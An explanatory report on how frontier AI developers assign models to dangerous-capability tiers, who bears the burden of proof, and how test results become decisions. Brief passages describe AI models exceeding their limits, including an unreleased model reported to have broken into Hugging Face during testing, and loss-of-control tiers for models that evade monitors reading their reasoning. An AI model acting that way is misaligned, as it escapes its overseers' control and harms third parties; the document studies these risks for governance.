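# How frontier AI models are assigned to dangerous-capability tiers, and who must show that the risk is mitigated

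## What are capability tiers, and what does a burden of proof mean here?

A capability tier is a group of AI models with a similar level of dangerous ability. A developer must have each tier's safeguards in place before it goes ahead with a model in that tier. These safeguards can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering and monitoring what users do with it, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

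The tiers apply to frontier models. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies accepted a definition of these as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Because this definition depends on what the most advanced models can do, a model can stop counting as frontier while its dangerous abilities stay the same.

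In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies and found that the most common concerns were cyberattacks, automated AI research and help with biological weapons. Many policies treat chemical weapons together with biological ones. Some add loss of control, which *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes as an AI pursuing goals or taking actions contrary to what its designers or users intend. Meta's policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation and misaligned models.

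The worry about biological weapons is that AI could help more people make them. Few people know how, and fewer still both know how and want to. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) considers a model that could act as an expert adviser to anyone with access to it, answering questions and looking at photographs of work in progress. Tight controls on DNA synthesis might still stop a well-advised amateur, so the danger also depends on things outside the model. Automated AI research is a less direct threat. OpenAI (2023) feared that a model able to do AI research on its own could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI.

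### The if-then idea and where it came from

The tiers rest on a conditional promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place or delay its work until they are ready. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. The safeguards must reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice out of the released model, and must make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

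A capability threshold is the line written in the "if", and a determination is the recorded decision on whether a model has crossed it.

The approach appeals partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same promise. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect safeguards then, while someone who thinks they will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing. The approach also suits AI because the technology's general progress is easier to predict than its particular skills. Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, which was the first company to adopt such a policy, compared this in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* to a car industry in which each new model might develop a dangerous ability on its own. As the Carnegie Endowment primer concedes, the approach fits some dangers badly, especially harms that build up through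 many small incidents and have no single moment at which to stop.

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea and advised companies on it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to state which capabilities it can handle with its present protections, and at what point it would have to stop until the protections improve. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Its tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), are modeled on the US biosafety levels, which set rules for laboratories handling dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). The policy placed Anthropic's then-current models at ASL-2, described ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later.

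OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded four kinds of risk (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) as low, medium, high or critical. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework named "Critical Capability Levels" but, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, let the company choose the safeguards for each level case by case.

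At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and Zhipu, voluntarily pledged to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in France. The UK and Republic of Korea governments recorded that the companies also pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. By December 2025, METR had counted four more signatories and twelve published policies, nine of which used capability thresholds. The first three companies to publish frameworks have all revised them. In its latest version, Anthropic (2026) separated what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

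### Two decisions

A developer working under such a policy has to decide which tier the model belongs to, and then whether its safeguards are sufficient for that tier. The two decisions require different evidence, and a developer can get either one wrong while getting the other right.

In 2023, Anthropic gave a practical reason for assessing a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. A thief who stole the weights could probably train the refusals away for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. Placement at ASL-3 therefore depended on the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not its safety training kept it from using them. The safeguards were tested separately by red-teaming, in which world-class experts attacked the product as users would meet it, with refusals and misuse detection switched on. The safeguards passed only if the experts failed to get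 seriously dangerous help.

OpenAI drew the same distinction with two scores. Its staff would run the same tests on versions of the model with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards determined how heavily the company had to guard the model's weights. With safeguards, a model had to score "medium" or below to be released and "high" or below to be developed further.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a version of its model, Heron, that doesn't refuse requests and has good tools. It finds that people with a little undergraduate biology do far better at the hard steps of a weapons project with Heron than without it, and correctly places Heron in the higher tier. The developer then trains Heron to refuse, adds a misuse filter to the chat product and secures the weights. Specialists spend sixty hours attacking the chat product and get nothing useful from it, and the developer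 releases Heron.

But the developer also sells access through a second route, where customers can train Heron further on their own examples. Nobody red-teamed that route, and the filter does not cover it. Within a week, a customer has trained the refusals away. The determination is still correct, but the second decision was a mistake because the developer drew a conclusion about both routes from evidence about one. Anthropic anticipated this kind of mistake in 2023 by requiring red-teaming of every form in which it offered a model, including access for further training.

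An error in assigning the tier can mean that nobody asks whether the stronger safeguards work. This would have happened if the developer had made its mistake earlier and left Heron in the lower tier.

### Burden, standard and default

Heron's developer had clear evidence about its model's abilities. When the evidence is thin or mixed, as it often is, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. In law, the party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses the point if it does not convince. This burden has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the question to be worth deciding, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides. A developer that runs a serious set of tests and publishes the results may well have met the burden of production, but to meet the burden of persuasion it must still convince whoever decides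 that the model is safe.

A judge or jury in a courtroom has no stake in the case, but under the early company frameworks, the company that had to prove its case usually also decided whether it had done so. At OpenAI in 2023, a Preparedness team gathered the evidence, an internal advisory group weighed it, and the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, which the board could reverse.

Outside evaluators, regulators and the public also have an interest in the answer. Evaluators, which may be government institutes or independent organisations, test models or review a developer's claims. Regulators can demand evidence and penalise developers that fail to provide it, where a law gives them the power. The public bears much of the risk but sees the least evidence. The Seoul pledges, as recorded by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, commit companies to share details with their home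 governments where appropriate, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including the public, take part in assessing the risks. Caputo and colleagues object to companies deciding how much risk everyone else bears, and want governments and public deliberation to decide it instead.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. Civil courts in many countries require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require far stronger evidence. The early AI frameworks stated their standards in words. OpenAI, for instance, wanted "dependable evidence" that a model at its critical level would not start critical-risk tasks without explicit instruction.

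The default is what happens when nobody has shown that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. One rule is to release the model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and another is to hold it back unless somebody shows that it is safe. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong, but can lead to opposite ones when it is weak.

Suppose Heron's developer had run only a small trial and the stronger safeguards were not ready. Twenty novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with Heron's help, and another twenty attempt it without. Eight succeed with Heron and five without it. The uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it, is 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +44 points. The result is consistent with a model that is no use to a weapon-maker and with one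 that is a great help. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 20 points.

The trial does not show whether the uplift is at least 20 points or below that. Heron is therefore released under "release unless shown dangerous", where somebody has to show that the uplift is at least 20 points, but held back under "hold back unless shown safe", where the developer has to show that it is below 20 points.

This clash depends on a demanding standard. Someone who started with no view about the uplift would conclude from the trial that there is roughly a 37% chance that Heron is over the line. If "more likely than not" were enough, Heron would count as safe and both rules would release it. If the standard is 95% confidence, neither side can make its case, so the default decides. In general, for a standard *s* above one half, the default decides whenever the probability that the model is over the line lies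 between 1 − *s* and *s*. At 95%, that range runs from 5% to 95%. Most people would presumably think it reckless to release a model when there is a 37% chance that it gives real help with a biological weapon, so a demanding standard seems natural here, but a more demanding standard also leaves more cases to the default.

The frameworks of 2023 and 2024 mixed the two defaults, but on safeguards their default was to hold back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restates the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures that keep the risk acceptable. The Seoul signatories would go ahead only if they judged that the residual risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place, would stay below their thresholds. For still more capable models, Amodei expected that Anthropic would need an "affirmative case" for safety, built on a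 detailed understanding of what goes on inside the model. Anthropic admitted at the time that such affirmative evidence was generally impossible to give. A rule to hold back until a developer meets a standard that nobody can meet amounts to a pause of unknown length, and METR acknowledged this for the most extreme capabilities.

For the choice of tier, however, the if-then formula puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model belongs in a higher one. A model stays in its current tier until somebody finds that it has capability X. Anthropic offset this by designing its tests to trigger somewhat below the capability level that worried it. Once a test triggered, the burden moved to the company. If the stronger protections for the model's weights were not in place, it would pause training until it had either shown that the alarm was false or added the protections.

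The more often the evidence is inconclusive, the more the burden of proof matters. The Carnegie Endowment primer predicted in 2024 that it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Anthropic has since described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

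## Which tiers do developers define?

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) defines two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The 2023 version had four grades. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because its staff had not used them in running the process.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

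A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger. It is Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm "with no ready precedent". In biology and chemistry, a High model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model can be High even if rival models already give the same help. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous agent, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish using laboratory equipment and no human help.

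A model reaches OpenAI's High tier for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown by either of two signs. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, made in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. It calls the second sign a lagging indicator; anyone could confirm it only after the company had been doing research at that speed for months.

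OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and must protect the model's weights during development. The details vary by domain. A High cyber model also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI staff use it on a large scale, while the only specific requirement for a High self-improvement model is tighter security. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework does not specify these safeguards, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

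OpenAI gives a domain tiers only if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be large enough, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody could have caused the harm in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI had tiers for persuasion in 2023 but removed them in this version because it judged that the harms of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe. It also removed the tiers for nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. In a domain without tiers, nobody has to show that a model falls below a threshold.

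OpenAI wrote a second set of tiers to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has Tiers 1 to 3 for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. But the harms they cover can be far smaller than under the first set, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI could reuse the wording because the thresholds describe what a model can do and don't mention how many people would die.

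The loss-of-control tiers are mostly new. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is escaping human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk but gives it no tiers, because it thinks monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

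### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic revised its policy three times in the three months after its February 2026 rewrite, reaching version 3.3 on 26 May. The CB-1 threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which could do much more damage. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern".

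The threshold for automated AI research has changed more. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The 2026 rewrite described a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the speed of AI progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the speed of progress. That threshold is harder to reach, because doubling researchers' productivity may not double the speed of progress if computing power or good ideas are scarce.

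OpenAI's speed indicator requires a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic's model would cross its threshold. OpenAI's would not meet the speed indicator, but it could still count as Critical under the other indicator, a superhuman research agent. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures the time between generations of its own models, Anthropic measures AI capabilities in aggregate, and the two companies use different baseline years.

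Anthropic also attaches different consequences to its thresholds. Its rewritten policy now relies on published Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models, and on a public list of safety goals. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. OpenAI's framework, at least as written, requires a halt at Critical.

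### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese framework

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. For weapons and cyberattacks, a model reaches the level when it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. For AI research, a model reaches one level when it substantially accelerates AI progress over its historical rate, and another when it can automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI.

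In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and then identified the scenarios that could produce them. A High model gives significant help towards one of these scenarios but is not enough to carry it out, and Meta will not release it until mitigations reduce the risk. A Critical model would uniquely enable one of these scenarios in a way Meta could not mitigate, and Meta would stop developing it.

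xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 uses test scores. For biological and chemical weapons, the company aims for a model that answers fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions put to it. For loss of control, it aims for a model that lies less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to be dishonest.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 as guidance for developers. It has two thresholds, called yellow lines and red lines. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger mitigations and a controlled release. If a model is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

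All of these texts change often, and revisions made in 2026 may have replaced some of the wording from 2025.

| Framework | Domain and tier | Threshold | What it triggers | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | Misuse safeguards and tighter security | Both: security in development, safeguards before release | Safety Advisory Group recommends, chief executive or delegate decides, board can reverse |
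| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, Critical | An expert could develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model completes the work alone | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | During development | Same as for High |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cyber, High | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, tighter security | Both | Same |
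| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cyber, Critical | Working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or new attack strategies carried out from a general goal | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | During development | Same |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Self-improvement, High | Equal to a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | Tighter security | During development | Same |
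| OpenAI, April 2025 | Self-improvement, Critical | "superhuman research-scientist agent", or five times the 2024 pace | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | During development | Same |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | CB-1 and CB-2 | Significant help with known weapons (CB-1) or novel ones (CB-2) | Account of risk and mitigations in a Risk Report, with safeguards to match | Both | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
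| Anthropic, May 2026 | Automated AI research | Doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities | Account of risk and mitigations in a Risk Report | Both | Same as for CB-1 and CB-2 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons and cyber | Enough help to attackers for additional expected harm on a severe scale | Security for the weights, and a safety case | Both | Internal governance councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyber, chemical and biological, High | Significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | No release until the risk falls | Before release | Senior leadership |
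| Meta, February 2025 | Cyber, chemical and biological, Critical | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Stop development | During development | Senior leadership |
| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical | Answers one in twenty restricted questions or more | More safeguards | Before release | Staff assigned to own each risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Several, yellow and red lines | Warning signs (yellow) or an intolerable risk (red) | Controlled release (yellow) or suspension (red) | Both | The developer that adopts it |

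### Outcomes, scores and expected harm

Most of these thresholds describe something happening in the world, such as a novice making a known pathogen. Developers can't test this directly, so they must infer from safer tests whether a model could enable it. Reasonable people could also disagree about what the thresholds mean. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-defended systems, but doesn't settle whether four out of twenty is many.

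Thresholds based on benchmark scores avoid disputes over whether a model has crossed them. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, wrote in its 2024 policy that a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, would trigger its tests for dangerous capabilities. Anyone with access to the model can run the benchmark and check the score. But a programming score is only loosely connected to the harm that Magic wants to prevent, so the threshold could flag a model that isn't dangerous or miss one that is.

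xAI's figure for restricted questions differs in another way, because it depends on how often the model answers. A model that knows how to make a weapon but refuses 97% of the time would meet xAI's target. OpenAI tests a version of its model that hardly ever refuses, so the same model could be High. xAI is in effect testing its safeguards, and a good result says little about what a thief could do with the weights.

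OpenAI has since proposed a numerical measure too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Whenever a company's models were about to cross a limit, the company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

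This is a proposal, and OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity, the proposed measure, is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and, as InfoCom notes, outsiders cannot verify them. A numerical threshold makes the burden of proof easier to meet only if someone outside the company can check the number.

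Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber levels depend on expected harm, which combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. Suppose that companies selling DNA start to screen every order. A model that could coach a novice through making a virus is as capable as before, so OpenAI would still rate it High. But the expected harm has fallen, so the model might no longer reach Google DeepMind's level. To show that a model is below that level, a developer may need evidence about attackers and defences as well as the model. This evidence is harder to collect and gives both sides more to argue over. OpenAI also considers likely harms, but mainly when it writes a threshold and much less when it decides whether a model has crossed it.

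### One model under three cyber policies

OpenAI placed Astra in its Critical cyber tier on 1 September 2026, the first time it had rated a model Critical in any domain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the steps. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them before OpenAI can develop it further.

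Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has only one cyber level. A model with Astra's abilities would very probably reach it, and Google DeepMind would then have to secure the weights and make a case for safety before release. But a weaker model, closer to GPT-5.6 Sol, might reach the same level. The framework has no higher cyber level that would separate the two models or require a halt.

The model would come close to two of the cyber outcomes in Meta's 2025 framework: breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them. Its tier would then depend on facts outside the model. If the model alone made such an attack possible and Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would be Critical and Meta would stop development. If attackers still needed other things they did not have, it would be High and Meta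 would hold back the release.

The same cyber abilities could therefore lead to a halt in development, a safety case before release, or a decision that depends on how much the model adds to what attackers already have. Anthropic's thresholds cover weapons and AI research, so cyber skill alone would not meet any of them.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, determines the tier and recommends safeguards. As in 2023, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The executive who makes this decision also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can act without the group. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and information. For the EU, OpenAI gives oversight to the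 board of its Irish subsidiary.

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, does not decide the tier. Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects.

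Google DeepMind and Meta also decide internally, so all four companies still judge their own evidence.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from safety-critical industries and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

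Almost all the companies were weakest on much the same items. They generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, name the capability at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks nobody had yet identified.

OpenAI, for instance, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no figure for the risk it would accept. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strong the evidence has to be, and the company can set a different standard for each model. OpenAI is more specific about pausing than the general finding suggests, because its Critical tier names capabilities that require a halt.

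The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with a detailed document could outscore a more careful company with a vague one. Anthropic's scores are also out of date because the company has since rewritten its policy.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models became Critical. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework, but gave no date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. In the breach, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face,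 a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical tier two weeks after the announcement, under the April 2025 text. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of that text by the start of December 2026, so its wording for High and Critical still applies.

The announcement indicates that OpenAI wants a new version to combine monitoring, alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and security in one set of rules covering both training and release. The 2025 framework focuses on the point of release and covers most of what happens before then only in the Critical tier. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release.

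OpenAI has already changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This shifts more of the burden of proof to OpenAI's developers, and does so earlier. However, the post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post without amending its framework.

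The delay matters most for the Critical tier, where the 2025 text requires a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let other work continue. OpenAI could argue that specifying those controls met the requirement. But the framework still contains no Critical standard to compare them with, so an outsider cannot use it to check whether OpenAI had done enough to continue.

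## How do test results become a tier decision?

After a developer sets its thresholds, it must determine whether a model has crossed them. It describes a threat, chooses a safe task to stand in for the dangerous one, gets the model to do that task as well as it can, and scores the result. It then compares the score with a cut-off it chose in advance and asks experts what the comparison means. The developer writes up the evidence, and someone with authority signs the decision.

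Mistakes early in this chain carry through to the end. If a developer tests for the wrong threat, a precise score will not correct the mistake, and the executive who reads the final report may have no way to notice it.

### From a threat to a score

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. Expertise, money and equipment are rungs the attacker already has, and AI can add more. The harm becomes feasible when the ladder reaches a gate. The same model might make the harm feasible for a well-equipped laboratory but leave a novice far short of it, so the developer has to decide which attacker to consider.

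In a system card, a developer reports a model's tests, determinations and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July, names a different attacker for each of its weapons thresholds. For CB-1, it is someone with basic technical training, and for CB-2, a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

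The developer then chooses a proxy task, which is a safer task that requires similar skills. Anthropic ran three automated tests related to known biological weapons. In the first, the model worked through long tasks about acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus. The second was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions that include images. In the third, the model tried to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. For novel weapons, Anthropic tested whether the model could design RNA sequences and predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly.

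Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, by prompting, tools or further training. Without it, a model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic therefore tested a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5, with its harmlessness safeguards removed, along with several snapshots from different points in training, and reported the highest score on each test. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 two months later, even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company judged that this did not affect its conclusions.

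*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of member practices by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends matching elicitation effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically do. It also recommends leaving some margin, because users often find better techniques soon after a release. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

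### From a score to a signature

Anthropic had a cut-off for each of the five tests. Opus 5 passed four of them.

| Test | Cut-off | Result for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| VCT | The average expert score, 0.221 | 0.59 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | All 10 pathogens get past at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |
| RNA sequence design | Better than three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants; a higher cut-off is the best participant | Passed the lower cut-off |
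| Virus-shell prediction | Better than a standard protein model used alone | Passed |

One of the virology scores, 0.802, passed its cut-off by 0.002. Anthropic uses the cut-offs to mark a "notable" capability that deserves attention, not the point at which a model becomes dangerous. It describes both novel-weapons tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient".

The final step from the scores to the CB-2 determination therefore depended on judgement. Anthropic had run a small experiment in which a model spent 24 hours and a $10,000 budget designing proteins without human help. An older model, Mythos 5, delivered all 30 designs. Anthropic ran an early snapshot of Opus 5 twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none because the model got stuck checking its own work. Largely because of weaknesses like these, Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than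 Mythos 5 and placed it below the threshold.

This was useful evidence that the five tests had not provided. But it came from three runs, and Anthropic gave no cut-off for it, so an outsider can't tell what result would have led to the opposite decision.

A developer can limit its freedom here by preregistering, which means writing down the method, scoring and analysis before the test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers do this to avoid adjusting the criteria after seeing the results. It also warns that preregistration is sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover a new test's flaws only while running it. Both points seem right, but a developer that can change a cut-off after seeing the score can always meet its burden of proof.

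The written report should let a reader follow the reasoning. The Forum suggests explaining how the developer chose each cut-off, giving margins of error and discussing what the testers might have missed. If Anthropic already has the safeguards a threshold calls for, it may spend less time discussing whether the model has crossed that threshold. This saves effort but leaves a less detailed record for the next model, which the company will probably compare with this one.

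Finally, a named person signs off on the decision and is formally responsible for accepting the remaining risk. According to the Forum, most developers keep their testers separate from the teams that build models, and some also separate the testers from whoever makes the decision. This lets the testers report bad news without direct pressure from the project.

### What benchmarks, red teams and trials can show

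Automated benchmarks are the quickest evidence to gather, since a developer can finish them within days and repeat them on every version of a model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company built a growing set of them to keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower "deep dives" led by experts.

Benchmarks are most useful for comparing models. If a new model consistently scores below one already judged safe to release without safeguards, the developer has a good argument that the new model is safe too. Benchmarks are less useful for a frontier model, because no higher-scoring model has been judged safe. They also test isolated pieces of a threat and leave out obstacles such as getting materials. As the Frontier Model Forum concedes, developers often don't check whether a benchmark measures what they think it does.

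In expert red-teaming, specialists work through a harmful plan with the model and judge how much it helps. They can notice problems that a benchmark would miss. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 was very good at reviewing literature and planning logistics, but the company concluded that the model had poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

But the experts are few, and they disagree. Two of the three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a score of zero, so replacing one of them could change the majority view. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below CB-2, but objected to the decision's heavy reliance on what may have been fewer than ten experts.

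An uplift trial, like the small one imagined for Heron, directly measures a model's effect on people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show.

The task given to participants limits what a trial can show. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would have succeeded with the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists another trial of written protocols, in which Claude Opus 4 raised raw scores by a measured factor of 1.82. These are large effects, but writing a protocol does not show that someone could carry it out in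 a laboratory.

Laboratory trials come closer to the real threat, but they are expensive and take months. They can overstate the risk because researchers give participants a clear goal, equipment and materials, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. They can also understate it, since participants may be less motivated than an attacker or worse at using AI. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such trials periodically to assess the general level of risk, because developers cannot run one for every release.

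### Easy tests and hard tests

A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing cells is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus, because the novice would need those answers. Failing this easy test is therefore good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but passing it shows very little, since the answers are in textbooks.

Suppose novices complete a harmless version of the whole process with the model's help, and similar novices without it almost never do. This test is hard to pass, so success is strong evidence that the capability is real. Failure is less conclusive, because the novices might have used the model badly or the trial might have been too small.

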